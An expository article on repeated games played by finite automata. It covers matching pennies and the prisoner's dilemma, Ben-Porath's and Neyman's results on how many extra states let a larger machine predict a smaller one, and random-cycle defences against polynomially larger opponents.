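# The advantage of the more complex player in repeated games between finite automata

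## Repeated games played by finite machines

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round, and each can base its action on what has happened so far. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every history that could arise. The number of strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. If each player has two actions, a strategy for three rounds contains one action for the first round, two for the second (one for each action the opponent may have taken in the first), and four for the third (one for each sequence of actions the opponent may have taken in the first two). That makes seven entries, and 2^7 = 128 different strategies. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the number of strategies written in decimal would have more digits than all the world's books have letters.

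No computer could carry out most of these plans, so since about 1980 some game theorists have studied players limited to strategies that a finite automaton, the simplest theoretical model of a computer, can carry out. They measure a strategy's complexity by the number of internal states the automaton needs. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) proves that in a zero-sum game, a player with exponentially more states than its opponent can do as well as if it saw each of the opponent's moves in advance, while a player with only polynomially more (such as k squared or k cubed against k) gains almost nothing. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) shows that even very generous limits on complexity can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, where unlimited players would defect throughout.

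### Two stage games

The stage game is the single game that the players play again in every round. Two of them carry most of the theory.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | −1 |
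| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

In matching pennies, if player 2 sees player 1's coin before choosing, player 1 loses 1 whichever side it picks. The game's pure maxmin, the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee when its opponent knows its action in advance, is therefore −1. If player 1 instead tosses the coin and player 2 can't see the result, player 1's expected payoff is 0 against either choice. This is the value of the game, which in a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee when it may randomize. Player 1 therefore gets 1 less per round when player 2 can predict its actions.

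In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects, and the players' interests overlap. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. If they play only once, nothing can be done about this. Repetition lets each player make its later moves depend on the other's earlier moves, and a machine describes compactly how it does so.

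### Machines and their size

A machine has four parts: a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the opponent's action. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) draws several of them as diagrams, with circles for states and arrows for transitions.

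The machine that always defects has one circle, and every arrow leads back to it. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, has two circles, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It starts in the cooperating state. From either state, it moves to the cooperating state if the opponent cooperates and to the defecting state if the opponent defects. The grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, has the same two circles and the same starting state. Only one arrow differs. If the opponent cooperates while the machine is in the defecting state, tit-for-tat returns to the cooperating state, while the grim trigger stays in the defecting state.

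That one arrow makes a difference against an opponent that defects in round 2 and cooperates in every other round, regardless of what the other player does. The numbers in brackets are the machine's own payoffs.

| Round | Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates (3) | cooperates (3) |
| 2 | defects | cooperates (0) | cooperates (0) |
| 3 | cooperates | defects (5) | defects (5) |
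| 4 | cooperates | cooperates (3) | defects (5) |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates (3) | defects (5) |

The grim trigger earns more here only because this opponent never retaliates. Either machine would cooperate forever against another grim trigger or against tit-for-tat.

A machine needs states to count. Rubinstein's example is a strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then returns to cooperating. It needs at least four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment, because a machine with fewer could not record how many rounds of punishment remained.

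Two machines with different numbers of states can behave in exactly the same way. For example, one could add a third state to tit-for-tat that no transition reaches, without changing how it plays. The size of a strategy is therefore defined as the number of states of the smallest machine that carries it out. After any history, a strategy prescribes a plan for the rest of the game, called its continuation. Neyman states that the size of a strategy equals the number of different continuations it can have. A machine's current state determines how it will respond to any future play, so two histories that call for different continuations must leave the machine in different states, and one state for each continuation is enough.

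Always-defect has one distinct continuation. Tit-for-tat has two, because only the opponent's last action affects how it continues. The grim trigger also has two, which are the original plan while the opponent has never defected and permanent defection afterwards. The rule "cooperate unless the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated" has infinitely many, because the opponent's surplus of cooperative rounds can grow without limit and each surplus calls for a different continuation. No finite machine can therefore follow this rule. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, defined a strategy's complexity as its number of distinct continuations and showed that this equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays the strategy.

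Size measures how hard a strategy is to carry out. Ben-Porath distinguishes this from how hard the strategy is to find, which he leaves out of the model. In one interpretation he offers, the players themselves have unlimited ability but act through limited devices, such as computers. Rubinstein concedes that size is also a crude measure, because it ignores how complicated the rule for moving between states may be.

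### Why play ends in a cycle

When a deterministic machine with k states plays one with m states, their current states determine both actions and both next states, and so all later play. There are only km possible pairs of states, so some pair must recur by round km + 1, and play then repeats what followed the pair's first occurrence. Every match between two such machines therefore has an opening part followed by a cycle of at most km rounds.

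When tit-for-tat plays a copy of itself that starts in the defecting state, play repeats every two rounds. The first machine cooperates and the second defects in round 1, and they swap moves each round after that. Each averages 2.5 per round, half a point less than under steady cooperation. A cycle can also be as long as the product of the two machines' numbers of states, which is the maximum. In matching pennies, suppose a two-state machine alternates heads and tails while a three-state machine repeats heads, heads, tails, and each ignores the other's moves. The pair of states first recurs after six rounds, in which the coins match three times and differ three times.

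The score is well defined because play between finite machines ends in a cycle. The payoff in these games is the average per round over endless play, and for unrestricted strategies that average need not exist. For example, alternating runs of heads and tails, each twice as long as the last, can keep the average oscillating forever. With machines, the opening before the cycle has a limited length, so its share of the average shrinks to zero and the score is the average over one cycle. Losses in the opening therefore don't affect the score, and a player can spend as many rounds as its states allow learning what it is facing, provided it ends up in a good cycle.

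### Choosing a machine at random

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, write G(k, m) for the infinitely repeated game in which one player chooses a machine with k states, the other chooses a machine with m states, and payoffs are averaged over the rounds. The numbers k and m are in effect upper bounds, since a player can always pad a machine with idle states. The player with the lower bound is the smaller player, and the one with the higher bound is the larger player. Each player chooses a machine before the first round, and the machines then play every round, so the infinite game reduces to a single choice by each player from a finite list. By Ben-Porath's count, when each player has two actions, there are n · 2^n · n^(2n) ways to specify a machine with n states, which is 128 for two states and about 10^24 for ten.

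If the stage game is zero-sum, G(k, m) is a finite zero-sum game and so has a value. In matching pennies with the smaller player as player 1, that value is at least −1, the pure maxmin. It is 0 when the bounds are equal, because the two roles are symmetric, and extra states for the larger player cannot raise it. The value therefore lies between −1 and 0, and its distance below 0 measures the advantage the extra states give the larger player.

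A smaller player that commits to one known machine will lose, because the larger player can work out each of its actions in advance and mismatch it in every round. The larger player needs no more states than that machine has to do this. The smaller player's defence is a mixed strategy over machines, in which it chooses a machine at random once before play and that machine then runs deterministically.

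The smallest case, k = 1, shows both the defence and its limits. There are only two one-state machines, always heads and always tails, and the smaller player tosses a coin to choose between them. If the larger player also has one state, the repeated game is just matching pennies with the same result in every round, so the value of G(1, 1) is 0. With a second state, the larger player can show heads for as long as the opponent shows tails, and switch to showing tails forever if the opponent shows heads. This machine wins every round against always tails and every round but the first against always heads. One lost round does not change the average over infinitely many rounds, so the value of G(1, 2) is −1. As k grows, the smaller player has vastly more machines to choose from at random, and a second state is no longer enough.

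Size matters because players randomize only when choosing a machine. The chosen machine is deterministic, so an opponent with enough states can in principle identify it. A machine that could toss a fresh coin in every round would need only one state to secure the value of matching pennies, and Neyman therefore calls the zero-sum theory of such machines trivial.

### Where the question came from

In the early 1950s, engineers were playing tic-tac-toe on SEAC, an early computer at the US National Bureau of Standards. The mathematician Alan Hoffman wondered what game theorists would think of it. Tic-tac-toe is fair because correct play by both sides ends in a draw, but it becomes unfair when each player must follow its program and one program is better. Hoffman told Neyman about this on a visit to Jerusalem in the spring of 1983.

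Robert Aumann's survey of repeated games, published in 1981, proposed modeling players of limited rationality either as finite automata or with bounded recall, under which a strategy may depend only on the last few rounds. Most of that material dates from a workshop on 10 August 1978, according to a note on a later version, *Repeated Games* (1985). Rubinstein traces the suggestion of using automata in economics to unpublished 1971 lecture notes by Marschak and McGuire.

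The first result concerned players with bounded recall. According to *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989), Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, analyzed a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the summer of 1978 in which each player remembers only the opponent's last action. A strategy specifies a first action, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so each player has eight strategies. Aumann and Kurz eliminated every strategy that never did better than some other and sometimes did worse, then repeated the process on those that remained. Tit-for-tat was the only strategy left for either player, though the reason was not apparent from the computation.

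Limiting a player's states and limiting its recall are overlapping restrictions, but they differ in what the player can remember. In a game with two actions on each side, a machine with at most 4^r states can carry out any strategy that looks back r rounds. For ten rounds, that is about a million states. But some small machines can carry out strategies that no fixed recall allows. Ben-Porath describes a player that punishes a first-round defection forever, but punishes a later defection only until the opponent cooperates again. Fixed recall is not enough because the player must always remember round 1. Ben-Porath gives the machine's size as three states, but counting continuations gives four, since the opening state differs from the later cooperating state and temporary punishment differs from permanent punishment. An automaton can remember one old fact and forget everything since, which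 is closer to how people with limited memories manage.

Neyman and Rubinstein then independently made the first two studies of games between automata. Rubinstein's players lose a tiny amount of payoff for every state they maintain, so they look for the smallest machine that earns a given payoff. Neyman instead capped the number of states, with no deduction for states below the cap, and the results on unequal players use his approach. He turned Hoffman's remark into a definite problem: if one player may use only machines up to a certain size, how large must the other player's machines be before it gains anything from that limit? In his talk *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, Neyman also framed the problem as one of prediction, asking how much "smarter" a player must be to choose a best reply to the other in most rounds, whatever the payoffs. Ben-Porath, then a master's student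 under Neyman, took up the problem in his thesis. A first paper followed in 1986, and the journal article, *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, in 1993.

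## How an exponentially larger machine comes to predict a smaller one

In matching pennies, the two-state machine that beats both one-state machines starts with the winning reply to an opponent that always plays tails. If it loses, it switches to the winning reply to one that always plays heads. A larger machine can exploit opponents with more than one state in the same way, by acting on a built-in guess about the opponent and switching to another when that guess is wrong. As the opponent's size k grows, the larger machine needs more guesses, and each guess takes up more states.

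### One fixed machine that beats every small one

Ben-Porath was the first to show in general that one fixed machine with m states can hold every k-state opponent to the pure maxmin if m is at least k times the number of strategies available to k-state machines. In matching pennies with k = 1, this bound is 1 × 2 = 2 states, the size of the machine just described.

The proof starts with a single known opponent that has k states. The larger machine has one state for each of these, in which it plays the best reply to the opponent's action. The opponent's current state and that reply determine the opponent's next state, so the larger machine can move to its own corresponding state. The two machines then stay in step, and in matching pennies the opponent loses every round. These k states of the larger machine form a block. Each state in the block uses only one transition against this opponent,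 the one for the action the opponent plays there. Ben-Porath uses the transitions for other actions to deal with all the other opponents.

Suppose the first opponent on the list is a copycat, which starts with heads and then repeats the larger machine's last coin. A copycat that keeps losing alternates heads and tails, so its block predicts heads and shows tails, then predicts tails and shows heads, and repeats. The next opponent, always heads, matches the block's prediction in round 1 but not in round 2, so we add a block that beats always heads and draw the free arrow to it. Always tails departs from the first block's prediction in round 1, so it gets a block too. An opponent that alternates heads and tails whatever happens needs no new block, because it already loses every round to the copycat's block.

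The construction continues through the list, adding a block whenever an opponent takes an action that has no arrow yet. The new block must fit the opponent's state at that moment. Each opponent adds at most one block of k states, so the total is at most k times the number of opponents. An unexpected action always leads to a block added later in the construction, so the machine eventually reaches a block that predicts the opponent correctly from then on.

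The larger player doesn't need to know which opponent it faces or keep its own machine secret. Even a smaller player who has studied every state of that machine can choose only among k-state machines. All of them lose, so choosing among them at random doesn't help.

In Kalai and Stanford's earlier model of repeated games, the two players in a robust equilibrium typically use strategies of the same complexity. That seems to conflict with the finding that extra states can bring a gain in a zero-sum game, and Ben-Porath traces the difference to randomization. Kalai and Stanford's players can't choose a machine at random, and without random choice a zero-sum game of this kind typically has no equilibrium, so their result doesn't apply to it.

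Ben-Porath's condition is sufficient, but it uses far more states than necessary. For k = 2 there are 26 different strategies, so the condition gives 52 states. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, played small machines against each other by computer and found one with ten states that is enough. Wolfram counts 22 opponents, which is the number left if strategies that differ only in their first move are treated as one. The scores below are averages over these 22 opponents, with 1 for winning every round and −1 for losing every round.

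| Machine | Average against two-state machines |
|---|---|
| Best with two states | 0.151 |
| Best with three states | 0.593 |
| Ten states, found by mutation | 1 |

The best four-state machine wins every round in the long run against 16 of the 22. To find the ten-state machine, Wolfram made random changes to a machine's actions and arrows one at a time, keeping each change unless it lowered the average. The resulting machine settles into different parts of itself against different opponents, much like Ben-Porath's blocks, although nobody designed it to. Against the 956 three-state machines in Wolfram's count, it averages only 0.603, and it fails to win when none of its parts fits the opponent.

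### Why a losing machine is easy to predict

The number of k-state strategies grows roughly as an exponential of k log k. For k = 10 in matching pennies, Ben-Porath's formula gives about 10^24 machines and therefore requires about 10^25 states, most of which are unnecessary. A full description of a ten-state machine covers how it reacts to heads and to tails in every state, and therefore to winning and to losing. If the larger player predicts correctly, the smaller machine never wins, so the half of the description that covers its reactions to winning is irrelevant.

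Suppose the larger player predicts every round correctly. It shows tails when the opponent's state calls for heads and heads when it calls for tails, so its reply depends only on the opponent's state. The opponent's next state depends only on its current state and this reply, and therefore on its current state alone. The opponent passes through at most k different states before returning to one of them, and then repeats the same cycle.

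Knowing such an opponent's next k actions and the point to which it returns is enough to predict it forever. In matching pennies, there are 2^k possible sequences of k coins and k possible return points, so there are k · 2^k combinations. For k = 10, that is 10,240 combinations, compared with 10^24 complete machines.

If the larger machine tries all 10,240 combinations in a fixed order, using ten states for each, it can fail because the opponent changes state during the tests. A combination that is right when the opponent is in one state may come up when it is in another, and by the time the opponent returns to the first state, the machine may be testing a different combination. The machine could therefore go through the whole list without testing any combination at a time when it is right.

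### Guessing a block at a time

Neyman solves this problem by choosing the guesses at random. The larger machine again consists of blocks of k states. Before play, the larger player fills each block with k guesses, one for each of the opponent's next k actions, and picks a return position between 1 and k. It draws all of these independently, with every possibility equally likely. The machine then runs without chance:

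1. In each state of a block, it plays the best reply to the action guessed there.
2. If the guess is right, it moves to the next state in the block.
3. If the guess in the last state is right, it jumps back to the block's return position and carries on from there.
4. If a guess is wrong at any point, it moves to the first state of the next block.
5. If a guess in the last block is wrong, it goes back to the first block.

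For example, suppose the opponent is the copycat and k = 2. Suppose also that the first block guesses tails then heads, the second guesses heads twice, and the third guesses tails then heads and returns to its first position.

| Round | Block and position | Guess | Larger machine shows | Copycat shows | Larger machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block 1, first | tails | heads | heads | loses |
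| 2 | Block 2, first | heads | tails | heads | wins |
| 3 | Block 2, second | heads | tails | tails | loses |
| 4 | Block 3, first | tails | heads | tails | wins |
| 5 | Block 3, second | heads | tails | heads | wins |
| 6 | Block 3, first | tails | heads | tails | wins |

From round 4 on, the larger machine wins every round. The first and third blocks contain the same guesses, but only the third succeeds, because the copycat is about to show tails when that block begins, whereas it was about to show heads when the first began. The return position also matters, because if the third block returned to its second position, the machine would guess heads in round 6, lose, and move on to a fourth block.

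Any wrong guess takes the machine out of its current block, so if it stays in one block forever, it is predicting every action correctly.

### The chance that a block succeeds

When the larger machine enters a new block, the current state of any opponent with at most k states determines that opponent's next action. If the opponent has |A| actions in the stage game, the larger machine's first guess is right with probability 1/|A|. If that guess is right, the opponent's second action is also determined, and the second guess is right with probability 1/|A|. All k guesses are therefore right with probability 1/|A|^k.

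After k right guesses the opponent has acted from k states in turn and is about to act from another. It has only k states, and it has been running like clockwork, so the state it has now reached must be one from which it acted earlier in the block. The random return position is the right one with probability at least 1/k. (It can be higher, because more than one return position works against an opponent with a short loop.) Each block therefore succeeds with probability at least

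1/|A|^k × 1/k = 1/(k|A|^k).

For k = 10 and two actions, this is 1 in 10,240. It doesn't depend on the opponent's state when the block begins, or on anything in earlier blocks, because every block has its own independent guesses. The probability that B blocks all fail is therefore at most (1 − 1/(k|A|^k))^B.

Neyman uses K · k|A|^k blocks, where K is a constant, so the probability that all of them fail is about e^(−K). Each block has k states, so the larger machine has K · k²|A|^k states in all, or 102,400 · K for k = 10 in matching pennies. With K = 5, it has 512,000 states and fails less than 1 percent of the time. Even if it lost every round whenever it failed, the smaller player's average payoff would be about −0.987.

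The table compares the two constructions in matching pennies. The first column of sizes uses Ben-Porath's formula, which counts every way of specifying a machine, even when several specify the same strategy.

| k | Ben-Porath | Neyman, with K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 billion | 4,000 |
| 10 | about 10^25 | 512,000 |
| 20 | about 5 × 10^60 | 2.1 billion |

Neyman's machine is much smaller, but its size still more than doubles with each state added to the opponent. At k = 100, it would need about 6 × 10^34 states.

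Neyman's theorem follows from this construction. For any c greater than |A|, c^k eventually exceeds K · k²|A|^k as k grows, however large K is. So if the larger player has at least c^k states, the value of G(k, m) approaches the pure maxmin as k goes to infinity. In matching pennies, for example, 2.001^k states are enough in the limit. But even with K = 1, 2.001^k doesn't overtake k² · 2^k until k is about 43,000, so the explicit formula is more useful for machines of moderate size.

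The larger player needs to know the payoffs of the stage game to work out best replies. All it needs to know about the opponent is an upper bound on its size, which it uses to choose the block length. The calculation holds for each k-state machine separately, so it also holds for any random choice among them. A smaller player who knows the whole method, but not the guesses the larger player drew, can't do any better.

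The larger machine also never identifies the opponent it has beaten. It only has to predict what the opponent will do while losing, which is much easier. Consider an opponent that shows heads until it wins a round and then shows tails forever. If the larger machine shows tails in every round, this opponent plays exactly like one that always shows heads. The larger machine could tell the two apart only by letting the opponent win a round, which would gain it nothing.

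### A fixed machine close to the smallest possible size

Ben-Porath's machine is certain to succeed, while Neyman's is much smaller but has a small chance of failure. A machine can be both small and certain to succeed. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that for every k there is a fixed machine, of size 2^k times a polynomial in k, that wins all but finitely many rounds of odds and evens (matching pennies) against every k-state opponent. Makarov later added a note crediting an anonymous reviewer with pointing out that others had already proved the main results in more general form.

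Neyman's probability calculation yields such a machine. Let N be the number of k-state machines. With enough blocks, the probability that a randomly drawn machine fails against any particular one of them is below 1/N. The probability that it fails against at least one of them is then below N × 1/N = 1. At least one possible draw must therefore beat every opponent, and the larger player can use that one.

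For k = 10, N is about 10^24. Bringing the failure probability below 10^(−24) takes about 566,000 blocks, or 5.7 million states. Another 50,000 blocks would make more than 99 percent of the possible draws successful against every opponent. The number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of N, which is roughly proportional to k log k, so certainty adds only a polynomial factor to the machine's size.

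Makarov also proved that no machine can do this with many fewer than 2^k states. The reason is that a k-state opponent can ignore the other player and repeat any of the 2^k sequences of k coins forever. To win every round in the long run against one of these opponents, the larger machine must reach a state from which it predicts the whole sequence correctly. That state determines its prediction of the first coin. If the prediction is right, the state also determines the machine's next state, and therefore its prediction of the second coin, and so on. From any given state, the machine can thus predict only one sequence of k coins without a mistake, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^k sequences.

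### Tolerating a few mistakes

This lower limit applies to a machine that must win every round from some point on. A larger player that is allowed to lose an occasional round needs somewhat fewer states. Neyman and Spencer proved that for every ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that, in matching pennies with k large enough, a larger player with more than 2^((1−δ)k) states can hold the smaller player's average payoff below −1 + ε.

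Their machine also works through random blocks, but it doesn't abandon a block at the first mistake. Each block is slightly longer than k and holds a random sequence of the larger machine's own actions, with the start and end of a loop marked at random. The machine plays up to the start of the loop without checking anything, then counts the successful rounds within the loop. If the share of successful rounds is high enough, it repeats the loop. Otherwise it moves to the next block. The counter multiplies the number of states by at most the length of a block, which is small compared with an exponential.

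Tolerating a few mistakes helps because it makes many more sequences acceptable. Of the 2^100 possible sequences of 100 coin guesses, only one is entirely right, but about 79 million contain at most five mistakes. A block of random guesses is therefore about 79 million times as likely to succeed if five mistakes are allowed, so the machine needs fewer blocks.

After a mistake, the opponent receives a coin that it wouldn't have received while losing, so it may jump to a state outside its usual path. The proof requires two rounds, both well away from any mistake, in which the opponent is in the same state, so it excludes a fixed number of rounds on either side of each mistake. About k rounds must still remain for the opponent's state to repeat among them, so the blocks must be longer than k. Longer blocks require more guesses, and each additional guess halves the probability of getting the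 whole sequence right.

Neyman and Spencer show that tolerating mistakes raises the probability of success when the mistakes are rare enough. If mistakes make up a share x of the rounds, each tolerated mistake multiplies the number of acceptable sequences by at least about 1/x, which becomes very large as x shrinks. Each mistake also requires a fixed number of additional rounds, but these reduce the probability of success only by a fixed factor. When x is small enough, each block succeeds with probability at least 2^(−(1−2δ)k). The machine has about 2^((1−δ)k) blocks, so the expected number of successes is at least about 2^(δk). This number grows without limit as k increases, and the probability that every block fails goes to zero.

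Once the larger machine has found a good loop, it repeats the same actions on each pass regardless of what the opponent does. If the opponent is in the same state at the start and end of the loop, it goes through the same states on every pass, so the few mistakes recur in the same places and no new ones appear.

To bring the average within 0.1 of −1 in matching pennies, the inequalities in the proof require a δ of around 10^(−70), which is too small to save any states at a realistic size. But the proof doesn't try to find the largest δ that works, and the theorem is more useful for what it shows about the threshold. Neyman and Spencer conclude that the value doesn't jump at 2^k. With 1.999^k states, they write, it is already quite close to −1, though still strictly above it.

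### The threshold in other games

In a general stage game, Neyman and Spencer's threshold is m^k, where m is the smaller of the two players' action counts. In rock-paper-scissors, both players have three actions, so the threshold is 3^k, or 59,049 for k = 10.

The larger player's own number of actions matters because it can guess which of its actions is the best reply, rather than guess the opponent's action, and judge from the payoff whether it was right. If the smaller player has ten actions and the larger player has two, the larger player has a 1 in 2 chance per round of guessing the best reply, but only a 1 in 10 chance of guessing the opponent's action. For k = 10, this lowers the threshold from 10 billion to 1,024. If the smaller player has fewer actions than the larger one, guessing the smaller player's actions is easier, as in Neyman's original construction.

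This threshold is necessary and sufficient for the larger player to succeed whatever the payoffs are. In logarithms, (log m)/k must, in the limit, be at least the logarithm of the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. The value of G(k, m) then approaches the pure maxmin in every stage game with those numbers of actions. If (log m)/k stays below that level by a fixed amount, the value stays a fixed distance above the pure maxmin in at least one stage game. Neyman and Spencer's example is a game in which each of the smaller player's useful actions has exactly one winning reply, different for each action, so no reply wins against several of them. With two actions on each side, this game is matching pennies.

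Many games require fewer states than the general threshold. Suppose each player has ten actions, so the general threshold is 10^k, but the larger player's best reply is always one of the same two. The larger player then has to guess only between those two, so c^k states are enough in the limit for any c above 2. In some games, the smaller player has a single action that guarantees it the value even if the opponent knows the action in advance. The pure maxmin then equals the value, and the larger player gains nothing from prediction at any size. Neyman and Spencer leave open how to calculate the exact threshold for a given stage game.

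## Why a moderately larger machine gains almost nothing

In matching pennies, a larger player with somewhat more than 2^k states can predict any k-state machine. Ben-Porath's main theorem covers larger players with far fewer states. If k grows without limit and (log m)/k goes to 0, the value of G(k, m) approaches the value of the stage game. In matching pennies, the smaller player's average payoff then approaches 0, which is what it would get against an opponent of its own size.

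The condition allows very unequal players. If m = k^3, (log m)/k (with natural logarithms) is 0.69 for k = 10, but only 0.02 for k = 1,000 and 0.00004 for k = 1,000,000. The ratio also goes to 0 if m is k^100, or even 2^√k, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of k. It doesn't go to 0 if m grows like c^k for some fixed c above 1, even 1.001.

### Hiding behind a random cycle

To defend itself, the smaller player tosses a coin k times before play and writes one result into each of its machine's k states. The machine moves from each state to the next, and from the last back to the first, whatever the opponent does. It therefore shows the same sequence of k coins over and over.

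The opponent could mismatch the coins in every later round if it recorded them during the first pass through the cycle, but recording them takes states. With k = 2 there are four possible sequences, so the opponent needs four different states at the end of the first pass to tell them apart. With k = 1,000 there are 2^1000 sequences, or about 10^301, and a machine with a million states can distinguish at most a million of them. Since a million is about 2^20, such a machine carries at most about 20 bits from one pass to the next, but recording all the coins takes 1,000 bits.

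The proof uses this shortage to bound how much the smaller player can lose. Neyman gives a short version, which is easiest to follow in matching pennies with k = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000.

### The proof for a thousand coins

Suppose the larger machine begins a pass in a particular state, which the larger player fixed without knowing the coins. The machine's rules then determine its first coin, and each later coin based on what the smaller player has shown so far in the pass. Because the smaller player's tosses were independent, the earlier coins give no information about the next one, so every round is an even bet whatever happened before it. To lose more than 0.2 per round on average, the smaller player would have to lose more than 600 of the 1,000 rounds.

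Azuma's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of such a bad run. If a player makes k even bets of one point each, the probability of a net loss of λ points or more is at most e^(−λ²/2k). With λ = 200 and k = 1,000, the bound is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. The inequality holds for any betting strategy, including one that takes all earlier results into account. In *Martingales, the Doob Martingale, and Azuma-Hoeffding Tail Bounds*, Valiant and Wootters (2026) apply it to a gambler who bets on fair coin flips.

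This argument does not apply directly to the second pass, because the larger machine has now seen all 1,000 coins and its state may depend on them. A well-designed machine will have moved to a state that does well against those coins. But it has only a million states to choose from, and each determines a complete plan for the next 1,000 rounds. The larger player chose all million plans without knowing the coins, so the bound of e^(−20) applies to each plan separately. The probability that at least one of them wins more than 0.2 per round is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is a million times e^(−20), or about 0.002.

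So at least 99.8 percent of the time, the smaller player draws a sequence against which none of the opponent's million states is a good starting point. It then loses at most 0.2 per round in the second pass and every later one, because the opponent always begins a pass in one of those states. Even if the smaller player lost every round in the remaining 0.2 percent of cases, its expected average payoff would be no worse than about −0.202, although the opponent has a thousand times as many states.

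The larger player does not benefit from choosing its machine at random or from knowing exactly how the smaller player draws its coins. The bound holds for each machine the larger player could choose, as long as it chooses without seeing the result of the draw.

### How the loss shrinks as both machines grow

A slightly different calculation gives a limit on the expected loss without first fixing a threshold such as 0.2. Let L be the smaller player's total loss over one pass against one of the m plans. The lemma that Valiant and Wootters use to prove Azuma's inequality implies that the expected value of e^(tL) is at most e^(t²k/2) for any positive t. For the worst of the m plans, the corresponding expected value is at most m times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected loss against the worst plan is at most (ln m)/t + tk/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln m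 / k). Dividing by the k rounds of the pass then gives

expected loss per round ≤ √(2 ln m / k).

The theorem for matching pennies follows because the right-hand side goes to 0 whenever (log m)/k does. The table shows the limit for three polynomial advantages.

| Smaller player's states | m = k² | m = k³ | m = k^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.166 | 0.204 | 0.372 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.136 |
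| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.017 |

Squaring the larger player's size raises the limit by a factor of only √2, because the limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of that size. The figures are upper limits, and the true losses may be much smaller. For two players with 1,000 states each, the formula gives a limit of 0.118 per round, although the value of the game is exactly 0 by symmetry.

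Neyman also states a version of the guarantee for any fixed number of rounds. A short game is no more dangerous for the smaller player. During the first pass, the opponent knows nothing about the coins still to come, so the smaller player's expected loss is 0.

In other stage games, the smaller player draws each of its k actions from an optimal mixed strategy for a single round. The expected payoff in every round is then at least the value of the stage game, whatever the opponent does, and the rest of the proof carries over with constants that depend on the payoffs. The larger player can also use a random cycle, which keeps the smaller player from getting much more than that value. The value of G(k, m) therefore converges to the value of the stage game.

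Ben-Porath's original proof further explains why prediction fails. It groups the rounds of a pass by the opponent's action, whatever plan the opponent follows. For almost every random cycle, the smaller player's actions within each group occur in nearly the proportions of its optimal mixed strategy, unless the group is too small to matter. In matching pennies, the smaller player shows heads in about half of the rounds when the opponent shows heads and in about half of the rounds when the opponent shows tails, so the opponent's choice is almost unrelated to the coin it is trying to mismatch.

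### When one fixed sequence is enough

The smaller player has to draw its cycle at random, because an opponent of the same size can beat any machine it knows in advance. A player with a large enough lead in size doesn't need to randomize. Neyman proves that if (k log k)/m goes to 0, a larger player with m states has a fixed sequence of at most m actions that, repeated forever, secures the value in the limit against every k-state machine. This condition requires m to grow faster than k log k, which itself grows only a little faster than k.

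The proof adds up probabilities as before, but over all k-state machines instead of over the states of one machine. This covers every position in which a pass might begin, because a k-state machine started from a different state is another k-state machine. The sum therefore depends on how many such machines there are. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, show that k-state machines can implement roughly k^k different strategies when the opponent has two actions. They divide the number of ways to specify a machine by k!, since relabeling the states doesn't change how a machine plays. For k = 10, their formula gives at most 2.8 × 10^17 strategies.

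By Azuma's inequality, a sequence of n random coin flips loses more than 0.2 per round to any given k-state strategy with probability at most e^(−n/50). If n is more than 50 times the natural logarithm of the number of such strategies, these probabilities add up to less than 1. So at least one sequence of that length loses at most 0.2 per round to every k-state opponent, and the larger player can use it. For k = 10, 2,010 flips are enough.

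| Opponent's states | Length of a sufficient fixed sequence | Length divided by opponent's states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,010 | 201 |
| 100 | about 31,600 | 316 |
| 1,000 | about 430,200 | 430 |
| 10,000 | about 5.5 million | 545 |

In the last column, the ratio rises by a little over 100 with each tenfold increase in the opponent's size, which is what "slightly faster than in proportion" means here. The ratios are large because they are calculated for a loss of at most 0.2 per round, and a stricter limit would make them larger. They come from a simple counting argument, so shorter sequences may also work.

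The larger player can publish such a sequence in advance. Even if an opponent with ten states studied all 2,010 coins and picked the best of its machines, it couldn't win more than 0.2 per round, because none of its machines can follow the sequence.

This protection depends on the opponent having to keep track of its own place in the sequence. If the opponent also had a clock, it could follow a list with one action for every round. Neyman points out that, for every fixed strategy, some such list holds that strategy's payoff to the pure maxmin in every round. In matching pennies, the list contains the opposite of each published coin.

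A random cycle protects against opponents with clocks. The proof assumes only that the opponent has at most m possible continuations when a pass begins. These can differ from pass to pass, so the opponent's strategy may have infinitely many in total, but the bound on the expected loss stays the same.

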